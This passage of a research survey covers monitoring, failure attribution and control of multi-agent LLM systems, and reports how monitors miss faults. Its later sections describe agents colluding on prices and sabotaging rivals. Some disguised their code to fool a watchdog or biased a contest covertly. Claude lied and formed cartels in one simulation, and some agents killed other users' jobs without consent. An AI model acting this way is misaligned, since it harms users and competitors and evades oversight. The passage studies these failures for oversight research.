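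The full regression explains 37% of the variance in results it was not fitted to, or 41% with a different measure of model capability. A much simpler version, using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added about one percentage point. The full version picked the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models on web research, however, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would perform best.

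Planting errors and tracking them would be more direct. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors, then combines those responses according to the workflow's structure. The method can predict which systems spread errors more than others.

### What a central checker can catch

Direct counts of errors are better evidence that checking works. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some form of checking made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralized teams were especially good at avoiding omissions, in which an agent overlooks something already established. Their omission rate was 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

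Because an orchestrator receives the original task and all the workers' results, it can catch errors that the workers can't. In the company purchase example, an agent that studies only revenue has no reason to doubt its figure. The orchestrator can compare that figure with the interest payments and ask the agent to recheck it. In the same way, it could notice that the coding agents had mixed up cents and dollars.

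But the independent teams were an unusually weak comparison, because the researchers deliberately gave them no way to compare answers or vote. The results show that some checking is better than none, but not whether an orchestrator has to do it. A vote among agents that each attempt the whole task might have worked as well, since voting did as well as debate in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent attempts.

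An orchestrator can also become a bottleneck. With three workers and five rounds, it reads up to 15 reports. With a thousand workers, it would read up to 5,000, and the workers might have to wait for its reply before continuing. It could read short summaries instead, but it might miss the details that reveal a contradiction. Letting workers talk to one another is not a simple remedy either, because coordination failures, such as misread messages or clashing assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

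A central agent is also a single point of failure. Kim and colleagues tested this indirectly by mixing strong and weak models on web research. A centralized team of only GPT-5 agents got 34% of the answers right. Replacing only the orchestrator with the much weaker GPT-5 nano lowered accuracy to 21%, nearly as large a drop as replacing all the workers instead, which lowered it to 19%. Google's models showed a similar pattern, but a weaker orchestrator did little harm with Anthropic's models. The orchestrator also divides up the task, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss came from poor checking rather than poor planning.

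Groups without a centre avoid this weakness, at least for simple faults. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, a group of seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth agent that failed at every step. But the faulty agent only produced error messages and published nothing. An agent that published plausible false findings would be a harder test.

### How uncertainty passes through a vote

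Voting removes the orchestrator but still needs a program to collect and combine the answers, and that program can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk in a method for estimating how reliable a whole system is. The method gives a range of failure or success rates, called a reliability envelope, instead of a single figure.

1. The researchers test each agent on easy and hard cases. They then estimate its failure rate under many different starting assumptions and keep the lowest and highest results.
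2. They work out how often the whole system would fail at each end of those ranges, given the rule that combines the agents' answers.
3. They weight the results by the mix of easy and hard cases that they expect in real use.

For a majority vote among three agents, let v be the chance that the voting program fails and q the chance that at least two agents fail. The system then fails with probability

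v + (1 − v)q

Adding more agents may reduce q, but the failure rate can never fall below v.

The researchers applied this to a system that reads official web pages and lists the hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is flammable. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right statements. None of the models failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement, so the table counts failures only on the other seven. The estimated failure rates cover both groups, assuming that 80% of real cases are like the harder seven.

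| | Failures on harder substances | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, predicted from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was much more reliable than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one alone. Voting protects a developer who might otherwise have chosen one of the two weaker models, but it also lets those models outvote the best one when they make the same mistake.

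The prediction assumes that the voting program fails once in a thousand cases. If it failed 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. Shared causes of failure mattered less in this example. Even if every failure of the best model had a cause that affected all three, the upper estimate would rise only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because most predicted failures come from the two weaker models.

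In practice, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. The exception occurred when a call to Gemini failed, leaving only two answers. The backup rule then required both remaining models to agree on each hazard statement, and one had left a statement out. The calculation had not included this backup rule.

Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that more agents can make a reliability claim more defensible without making the system more reliable. Their method estimates separately how much risk comes from each agent, from shared causes and from the voting program. An auditor can challenge any of these estimates and see how the total would change. In this case, the developer could show that most of the uncertainty came from limited testing of the agents, and that more tests would reduce it. This breakdown supports a reliability claim better than an average benchmark score does,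 but the developer might still get fewer wrong answers by using GPT-5-mini alone.

The experiment is too small to settle which option is safer. A model that misreads a page once may well misread it again, so ten readings of the same page can't be counted as ten separate tests. When the researchers counted each substance as one test, the estimated failure rate was 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 5% to 41% for the vote. They suggest sending cases to a human reviewer when the models disagree, and including the reviewer's failure rate in the calculation. The reviewer would not see cases where all three models gave the same wrong answer.

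## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When someone notices that a group of agents has produced a wrong result, the overseer next has to work out which agent caused the failure and at which step. This is called failure attribution. Until the overseer knows this, any repair is a guess, and the same fault may spoil the next task.

Suppose four agents prepare a bakery's loan application. At step 3, the first agent copies the bakery's annual sales from its accounts as $840,000 instead of $480,000. The second agent uses that figure to forecast profits, and the third uses the forecast to work out how large a loan the bakery can repay. The fourth confirms that the application has every required section and reports success. A month later, the bank rejects the application because the loan is far too large for the business.

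The overseer now knows that the group failed. The second and third agents did their arithmetic correctly, although the third is the obvious suspect because it proposed the loan. To spot the original error, someone has to compare the figure with the accounts. Request tracing, which Google uses for its servers, would show which steps supplied figures to which others, but not that the figure from step 3 was wrong.

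Which agent to blame is also debatable. Either copying the figure correctly or checking it properly at the end would have saved the application. If the overseer fixes only the first agent, the final check will still miss the next wrong number.

### Fourteen ways for a group to fail

A widely used list of such faults is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). With six expert annotators, the researchers studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They sorted what went wrong into 14 types in three groups:

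- **Specification issues.** An agent ignores the task's instructions, repeats steps it has already done, or loses the history of the conversation.
- **Inter-agent misalignment.** An agent disregards what another agent told it, withholds information, or presses on without asking about an unclear request.
- **Task verification.** The group stops too early, or a check approves a wrong result, as the fourth agent's did in the bakery example.

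The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of labels on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If c is 50%, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94% of labels. The researchers developed the list by repeatedly comparing labels, so people new to it might agree less often.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models. Incorrect verification accounts for 9.1% of faults and stopping too early for 6.2%, about 15% together. Verification looks far more important when runs are counted instead of faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. No other type of fault differed as much between failed and successful runs, which makes sense if ordinary errors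 often become failures because of a bad check.

The list also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of the listed failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, don't arise when each agent keeps private records. Other failures appear instead, such as when one agent has a useful ability that the others never discover.

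### Defining the decisive error

MAST classifies faults that someone has already found. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests whether language models can find the agent and step that caused a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems.

Each log has one decisive error. The researchers count an agent's mistake in a failed run as decisive if the group would have succeeded had that action been correct, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts. In the bakery example, the wrong figure at step 3 and the empty check at the end both pass, so the decisive error is the one at step 3.

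Applying the rule takes judgement. In an example from *DCFA* (2026), one agent returns incomplete search results and another invents the missing information. *DCFA* treats the invention as the decisive error, but a reader who considers the incomplete search a mistake might blame that instead. For Who&When, three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, reading logs and settling disagreements. Each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

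Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was the best way to identify the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was the best way to identify the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time.

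To combine the two methods on the longer logs, the model first read the whole log and picked an agent, then went through that agent's steps one at a time. It found the right step 12.3% of the time, up from 4.4% for reading the whole log alone, but used nearly nine times as many tokens.

The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault in the hand-built system. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, but an overseer trying to undo a particular failure needs more information.

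### Better scores in 2026

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer methods do much better. The table shows the share of logs in which each method found the exact step. The scores for SDBL and AgenTracer are the best that *AgentSoV* cites, and the last row comes from *SIRCA* (2026).

| | Short logs (up to 10 steps) | Longer logs (5 to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
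| SDBL | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| SIRCA | 44.4% | Lower than on short logs |

On the longer logs, the best method in the table scores 3.5 times as high as GPT-4o but still misses the step that caused the failure in more than seven logs out of ten. A close answer can be good enough if a person then reads the surrounding steps. On the short logs, *SIRCA* came within one step of the error 56.9% of the time.

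Results are similar on larger benchmarks. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 long failed runs that people annotated. The paper's own method found the exact step in 24.1% of them, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method tested.

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers create failures whose cause they already know. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, made by planting errors in successful runs and keeping the cases where the planted error caused the failure. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters, trained to name the responsible agent, beat Qwen3.8-Max by 4.4 percentage points on Who&When Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.2 on TraceElephant, another of the newer benchmarks. Attribution may therefore not require the largest models. Planted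 errors might be easier to find than natural ones, though, because a natural failure can have several interacting causes.

Attribution can also be done faster, without having a language model write out its reasoning. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scored steps this way and took 79% less time per log than the fastest language-model method. The score depends partly on a step's position in the log, which could make the method less accurate on other datasets, because decisive errors tend to come early in Who&When, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), but often come in the middle or later in the runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined.

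Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark's labels. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve accuracy. Some logs had several plausible points of failure, and GPT-4o picked the earlier one, which the benchmark counts as correct, more often than GPT-5.1 did. A stronger model can therefore be marked wrong for a defensible answer, and a perfect score may be impossible.

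### Long logs, deep chains and large groups

The evidence on log length is the strongest. Zhang and colleagues divided the hand-built system's logs into five bands, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps. As logs grew, accuracy fell both for naming the agent and for naming the step, and in the longest band all three methods almost never found the exact step. Newer methods also lose accuracy on longer logs, although *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that modelling how errors spread kept step accuracy relatively strong across six length bands.

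People seem to find long logs harder too. In *TRAJDEBUG*, at least two of three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 91.9% of programming runs, which averaged 120. The two sets also differed in subject, so length may not explain the whole gap.

Greater interaction depth makes failures harder to trace, separately from length. *DataTrace* (2026) tests how well agents trace a visible fault in data back to its source. GPT-5 found the source 88% of the time when it was one link away and 67% of the time when it was three links away. GPT-4o-mini fell from 38% to 6% over the same range. If GPT-5's accuracy kept falling by the same proportion per link, it would be about 26% at ten links.

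Silent faults, where values drift but no test fails, were harder to trace than breakdowns. GPT-5 located the source of 78% of silent faults and 83% of breakdowns, while GPT-4o-mini located the source of none of the silent faults. The agents often detected the drift but could not confirm a single cause. GPT-5-mini did not name a cause in 60% of cases, but was right in 88% of the others. An overseer could use such a tool to settle some cases quickly and send the rest to a person.

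There is much less evidence on how the number of agents affects diagnosis. Guessing at random identifies the right agent in 29% of Who&When's short logs, which implies that a typical short log has only three or four agents. The hand-built system behind the longer logs has five. We can't infer from teams this small how much harder it would be to diagnose a failure among a hundred agents than among ten.

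Failures in larger groups would probably be harder to trace in any case, because the logs would be longer. On Kim and colleagues' curve, a team of ten already takes about 157 turns per task. If a turn is roughly one step in a log, that team's log would be longer than any in Who&When.

### Choosing which stages to watch

Reading whole logs takes a lot of effort, so a developer may want to monitor only part of the agents' work. *AgentSoV* borrows a technique from manufacturing, where engineers place sensors along a production line to find which station introduced a defect.

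1. The developer divides a run into stages, such as finding facts, analysing them and writing the answer.
2. A program turns each stage's output into a short list of numbers, which serves as the sensor reading.
3. The program learns from fault-free runs how a change at one stage usually carries over to the next.
4. It predicts how each possible fault would show up at later stages, and picks the stages whose readings best distinguish the faults.

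In the simplest case, a single number, F, describes how much of a deviation passes from one stage to the next. If F is 0.9 at each of two stages, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.81. If the second stage instead corrects most errors and has an F of 0.1, only 0.09 is left, and ordinary variation may hide it. A monitor therefore has to measure the deviation before that stage to find where the fault began.

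For a limited number of sensors, the program chooses the stages that maximise

log det(I₁ + I₂ + … + ηI)

Each term I₁, I₂ and so on is a matrix showing how much one watched stage reveals about each possible fault. The last term is the identity matrix times a small constant, η, which keeps the calculation stable.

In an invented example, stages A and B each give 4 units of information about a retrieval fault and none about a reasoning fault, while stage C gives 2 units about the reasoning fault only. With η set to 1, the determinant is the product of the total information about each fault, after adding 1 to each total. This gives 9 × 1 = 9 for A and B, and 5 × 3 = 15 for A and C. The program picks A and C because B, although it gives more information than C, only covers the fault that A already covers.

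On logs from Magentic-One, the hand-built system in Who&When, watching 10% of the stages located faults as accurately as watching all of them. But watching more stages gave better results on a set of tool-use tasks, where each step follows directly from the last. In a third dataset, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved accuracy, because those outputs obscured the signs of the fault.

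With every stage visible, the method was modestly accurate, finding the faulty stage in 39.3% of the Magentic-One runs and the responsible agent in 61.9%. GPT-5.5 found the faulty stage in 31.5% of the runs when it read each one in full. These scores aren't comparable with those for Who&When's longer logs, because a random guess was right 13.6% of the time on these runs and 4.2% on those logs.

The saving may not grow with the group. In the fitted model, an input's influence on a failing stage fell from 0.40 at one stage earlier to 0.13 at four stages earlier. If the traces of faults fade that fast, each monitor covers only a few stages, and the number of monitors must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the chain.

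What a monitor examines also determines what kind of failure it can find. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 runs of an early-stage accounting system on synthetic documents. Monitors that looked within a single run raised many alarms, all of them minor. Monitors that compared runs raised far fewer, but 24% of those were critical. A monitor that examined how the system's parts fitted together found the same faulty connection in every run.

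The researchers had also planted errors in some of the documents, but the monitors could not tell runs with those documents from clean ones because the system's structural faults hid the difference. Fixed rules then sent 243 critical alarms to people and 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking. This cut the human workload by a factor of 43, but reviewing those 243 alarms would not have revealed the planted errors.

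### Finding decisions that a person should check

Failure attribution begins after somebody knows that a run failed. An overseer would rather find the questionable decision earlier, while the work still looks successful. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests such early detection in software development and has three parts with 100 examples each.

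- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from a program's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description never settled.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to a program that contradict its description but pass all the existing tests, such as replacing an exact-match score with a looser one.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to find the decision that the user was about to question.

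The researchers also developed a way to organise the evidence before the monitor reads it. For a coding session, a program groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, then arranges the groups by task. For a finished program, it links related pieces of code and shows the monitor the ones that match the description. Every item keeps a pointer to its source. This process uses no language model, so the monitor's own model can't distort the evidence at that stage.

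The table shows how well monitors located the relevant evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each part uses its own measure. The averages are calculated from the published scores of eight models.

| | Average, original material | Average, organised evidence | Best model, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

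In FeedbackTrace, even the best monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in only 61% of sessions. When the evidence was organised, one version of GPT-5.6 found the right material more often but described the questionable decision slightly less accurately.

These tests show the effect of transcript length but not of group size, since each example is a single program or session. For three of the models, the researchers compared the smallest third of inputs with the largest third. On the original sessions in FeedbackTrace, the average score fell from 0.67 for the smallest inputs to 0.42 for the largest. Organising the evidence raised the score for the largest inputs to 0.53, recovering a little under half of the loss.

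### Nine audits of one system

An overseer can also look for faults in agents' instructions before the agents run. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, did this for a working system of seven Claude agents that manage software tickets. Each agent has its own instruction file, and all seven share a file of common rules. Together the files run to about 7,150 lines. Over five weeks, other Claude agents audited the files, and Calboreanu had the defects fixed after each round.

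| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New defects | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

It took eight rounds to find all 51 known defects, and the ninth found nothing new. Someone who stopped after round 4, when only two defects turned up, would have missed 14. In the worst one, found in round 8, one agent labelled a number "priority_score" while the agent that received it expected "fix_priority", so the receiver could have sorted its work wrongly without any error message.

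The auditors found all five mismatches of this kind in round 4 or later. In the first two rounds, they read one file at a time and could not have seen them. They began comparing the sending and receiving agents' files in round 4, and read all eight files together from round 6. The late discoveries therefore partly reflect a better audit. Reading all eight files together from the start might have taken fewer rounds, but Calboreanu did not test that.

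One clean round is also weak evidence that nothing is left. In a separate test on a miniature set of instructions, Claude found a planted mismatch between two agents' files in two of three attempts. If that rate holds, one round will miss such a defect a third of the time, and two rounds in a row will miss it about 11% of the time. Calboreanu recommends requiring two clean rounds.

Using different models may also help. In the miniature test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five planted defects every time, while Grok 4.3 missed the same one in all three attempts. Claude and Grok missed different defects, so each could have caught what the other missed. But the test had only 114 lines and may have been too easy to reveal mistakes that the models share.

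The study followed one system of fixed size, so its nine rounds don't show how many a larger group would need. An audit of a thousand agents might be no longer than this one if they were all copies with the same instructions. But if each had its own instructions of similar length, the auditors would have to read nearly a million lines. That is probably too many for one model to read together, and the auditors could miss mismatches between files they never compared.

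## Groups of up to 80 agents working in shared projects and markets

The seven agents that Calboreanu audited had fixed jobs and written rules for handing work to one another. Agents that share a codebase, a budget or a market often have neither. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of 3 to 80 agents mostly had to organise themselves.

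An overseer could have spotted some of the resulting failures by reading one agent's transcript, but others showed up only when someone compared several agents.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In one successful experiment, Anthropic told 45 agents to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submitted flaw was valid and new. The group, which used the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 found by independent copies of the same model that were each assigned a different section of the code.

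The two totals aren't directly comparable, partly because the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the vulnerabilities the group found were also outside the core directories, which Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. The group's advantage came largely from choosing where to search. Its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they were still finding new vulnerabilities at a steady rate late in the run.

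The group found 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, or 57%. If those 21 were a fair sample of the flaws in the core directories, the group caught a little over half of all the flaws there, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 76%. It is probably in the lower part of that range, since the group and the independent agents are more likely to have both found the easy flaws.

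This kind of work is well suited to oversight. A reviewer can judge a reported flaw from the code and the report, without reading the other 44 transcripts, so the amount of review grows with the number of reports. If one agent misses a flaw, that doesn't break the other agents' work. But Anthropic gives no error rate for the arbiter, and a lenient arbiter would have inflated the count of 266.

### Up to 80 agents building one game

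Most software projects don't divide so neatly. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. The agents submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes that enter the shared program only when someone merges them.

The agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as groups grew, and the share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unresolved. The proposed changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

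Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its changes while also working on files that other agents were editing.

Anthropic also varied how the agents organised themselves. It only told some groups to form teams, gave others a list of teams such as programming and play-testing, and in others made one agent "CEO" to hand out assignments. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, team structure mattered a good deal on some tasks, but those tasks had answers that a program could mark.

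A monitor reading one agent at a time would probably have missed the scale of the problem. It would have seen competent code, a conflict with another agent's change, and an agent moving on to other work, all of which happen in healthy projects too. Counting open pull requests would have revealed the backlog, and this is easy at any group size. Opus 4.8 would have done well on the same count, though, and counting merges would not have shown that the game was unpleasant to play.

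### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents came online at once and each started a branch, a separate line of work in the shared repository. Eighteen of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". Two of these agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name, although they could have used practically any name.

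Other groups behaved similarly. Agents free to write fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Like programs that share faults, thirty such agents provide far fewer than thirty independent opinions.

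The habit becomes wasteful when the agents compete for something. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, about 20,500 requests per accepted job. It doesn't take many agents to do this, since 22 such programs would send 2.4 million requests in just over an hour.

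No single transcript would have looked alarming in either case, because the branch name was sensible and a program that checks a queue too often is a minor fault. An overseer has to compare agents to notice the duplicate names, which is easy because a program can search for repeated names. Whoever runs the queue would notice the flood of requests immediately. Giving every agent a unique prefix and a limit on requests would prevent both problems without a monitor, but somebody has to anticipate them. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

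### Prices set without a word

Copies of a model can also stop competing when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. In this standard economic game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until almost no profit is left.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". A monitor could detect this collusion by reading any one seller's messages. Anthropic then removed all the direct channels, and the agents colluded anyway by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Each transcript then showed only a seller checking rivals' prices and copying them, as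 many honest shops do. An overseer would need every seller's prices and their common cost to see that competition had stopped.

Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses, after Anthropic trained it to resist exploitation by other agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to other, business-specific training. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

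### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups also make bad decisions when their members hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know several good things about the first candidate. Each also knows one good thing about the second that nobody else knows, and together those facts make the second candidate the better choice. The group chooses the second candidate only if its members share what they alone know and take one another's facts seriously.

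Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, with groups of four agents discussing the case and then voting. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, because the evidence that all members shared favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

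That last result suggests that an easy way to oversee a small group is to give one agent all four sets of facts and ask for its decision. A monitor that reads each transcript separately can't tell that a fact one agent left out was decisive. But pooling all the facts becomes harder as the group grows.

Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter is also risky, because the dissenter may be lying. In another experiment, an agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents that trust others more would do better in the hiring case but worse with the scouts.

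### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic set up a conflict by asking three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies had four hours and didn't know about one another at the start. All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's work.

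Reading a single agent's transcript would have been enough to detect most of this. An Opus 4.6 agent wrote in its reasoning that it would make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript to fool a rival's watchdog. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its process-killing script an innocuous name. A monitor that read only the finished code would have had more difficulty detecting this behavior.

The cause was a contradiction between the agents' instructions. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, so an overseer reading only one transcript could not have found the conflict. Stopping only the most aggressive agent would have let another one win and left two users with the wrong program.

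The endings varied greatly by model. Each model had 120 runs. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

Some truces should also trigger an alert. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages and let the winner take over the project. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up on what their users had asked for. A monitor looking for sabotage would have missed this because the agents negotiated politely.

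### Agents that serve different users

Agents working for different people can get in one another's way even when their instructions don't conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that several people's agents can already add to one DoorDash food order, and that Slack has channels where a whole team works alongside its agents. The paper tested how well this works in 77 scenarios, 74 of which form a benchmark called MAMUBench. It compared a coordinator, which is one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another.

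There were four environments. In the first, researchers share an overnight budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers need their changes tested and merged before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients, and each of the 17 to 52 agents acts for one caller. In the fourth, people share a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them makes a specific request. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome unless stated otherwise.

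| | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead that ranked jobs by value. Teams serving 4 or 8 users then beat the coordinator |
| Merge deadline | 92% | 81% | A lead, a stated order of priority, and dropping the last change. The team reached 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day. The team reached 95.3% |
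| Group orders | Met the request about twice as often as the team | – | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of failed runs, compared with 46% for simply trying again |

The computing budget is the clearest example of what happens as teams grow. From 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. With Sonnet 5, a team of 16 had about 1.6 active agents, fewer than the roughly 2.6 in a team of 4. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. An idle agent's transcript contains no error to flag. Waiting may even be considerate when others have more urgent jobs, but it became a problem because nearly all the agents waited.

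*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the ordinary effect of having more agents that can each make a mistake. With a model called Sol, each agent in a team of ten got its final action right 96% of the time. The team succeeded only if all ten were right, so its expected success rate was 0.96¹⁰ = 66.5%, close to the actual 68.9%. With another model, Muse, the share of agents that queried for information fell from 48% in teams of two to 18% in teams of ten. The formula for escaped errors can describe Sol's teams but not Muse's, because it assumes that an agent's chance of error stays the same as the group grows.

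Some of the damage in *Worse Together* was easier to see. GPT and Qwen agents killed or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. A monitor could spot the command in one transcript, but it would have to read the other agent's messages to know whether the job's owner had agreed. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an overseer that watched only the group's total output would usually have seen an improvement.

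More communication didn't reliably help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81.0%) than with it (69.5%), probably because all the agents could still read the shared patient notes. When facts about a patient arrived through several calls, in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, one agent eventually had every relevant fact, but nobody acted on them in time.

Group orders failed for a more mechanical reason, which was that agents often checked out before reading their messages. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, but it had read the request before checking out in only 47% to 67% of them. A rule in the ordering system made a difference, but putting a lead in charge of checkout did not. Such a rule requires few resources and works the same way for any number of agents, although each agent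 would have more messages to read in a larger group.

All four remedies depend on somebody owning the shared space. Paliskara and colleagues note that there may be no lead or agreed set of instructions where people's agents meet without prior arrangement. Studying these groups also takes a lot of computation. One pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios with an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario, and a monitor that read everything would add to that.

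### Why safe members may not make a safe group

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, and would like to conclude that a group is safe if each agent in it passes. Anderson argues that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can lack a property that all its members have, or acquire one that none of them has.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In their model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person may stop a harmful one. The person sometimes chooses badly, however, so a sufficiently confident agent prefers not to ask. If the agent's estimate of the action's value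 follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how erratic the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

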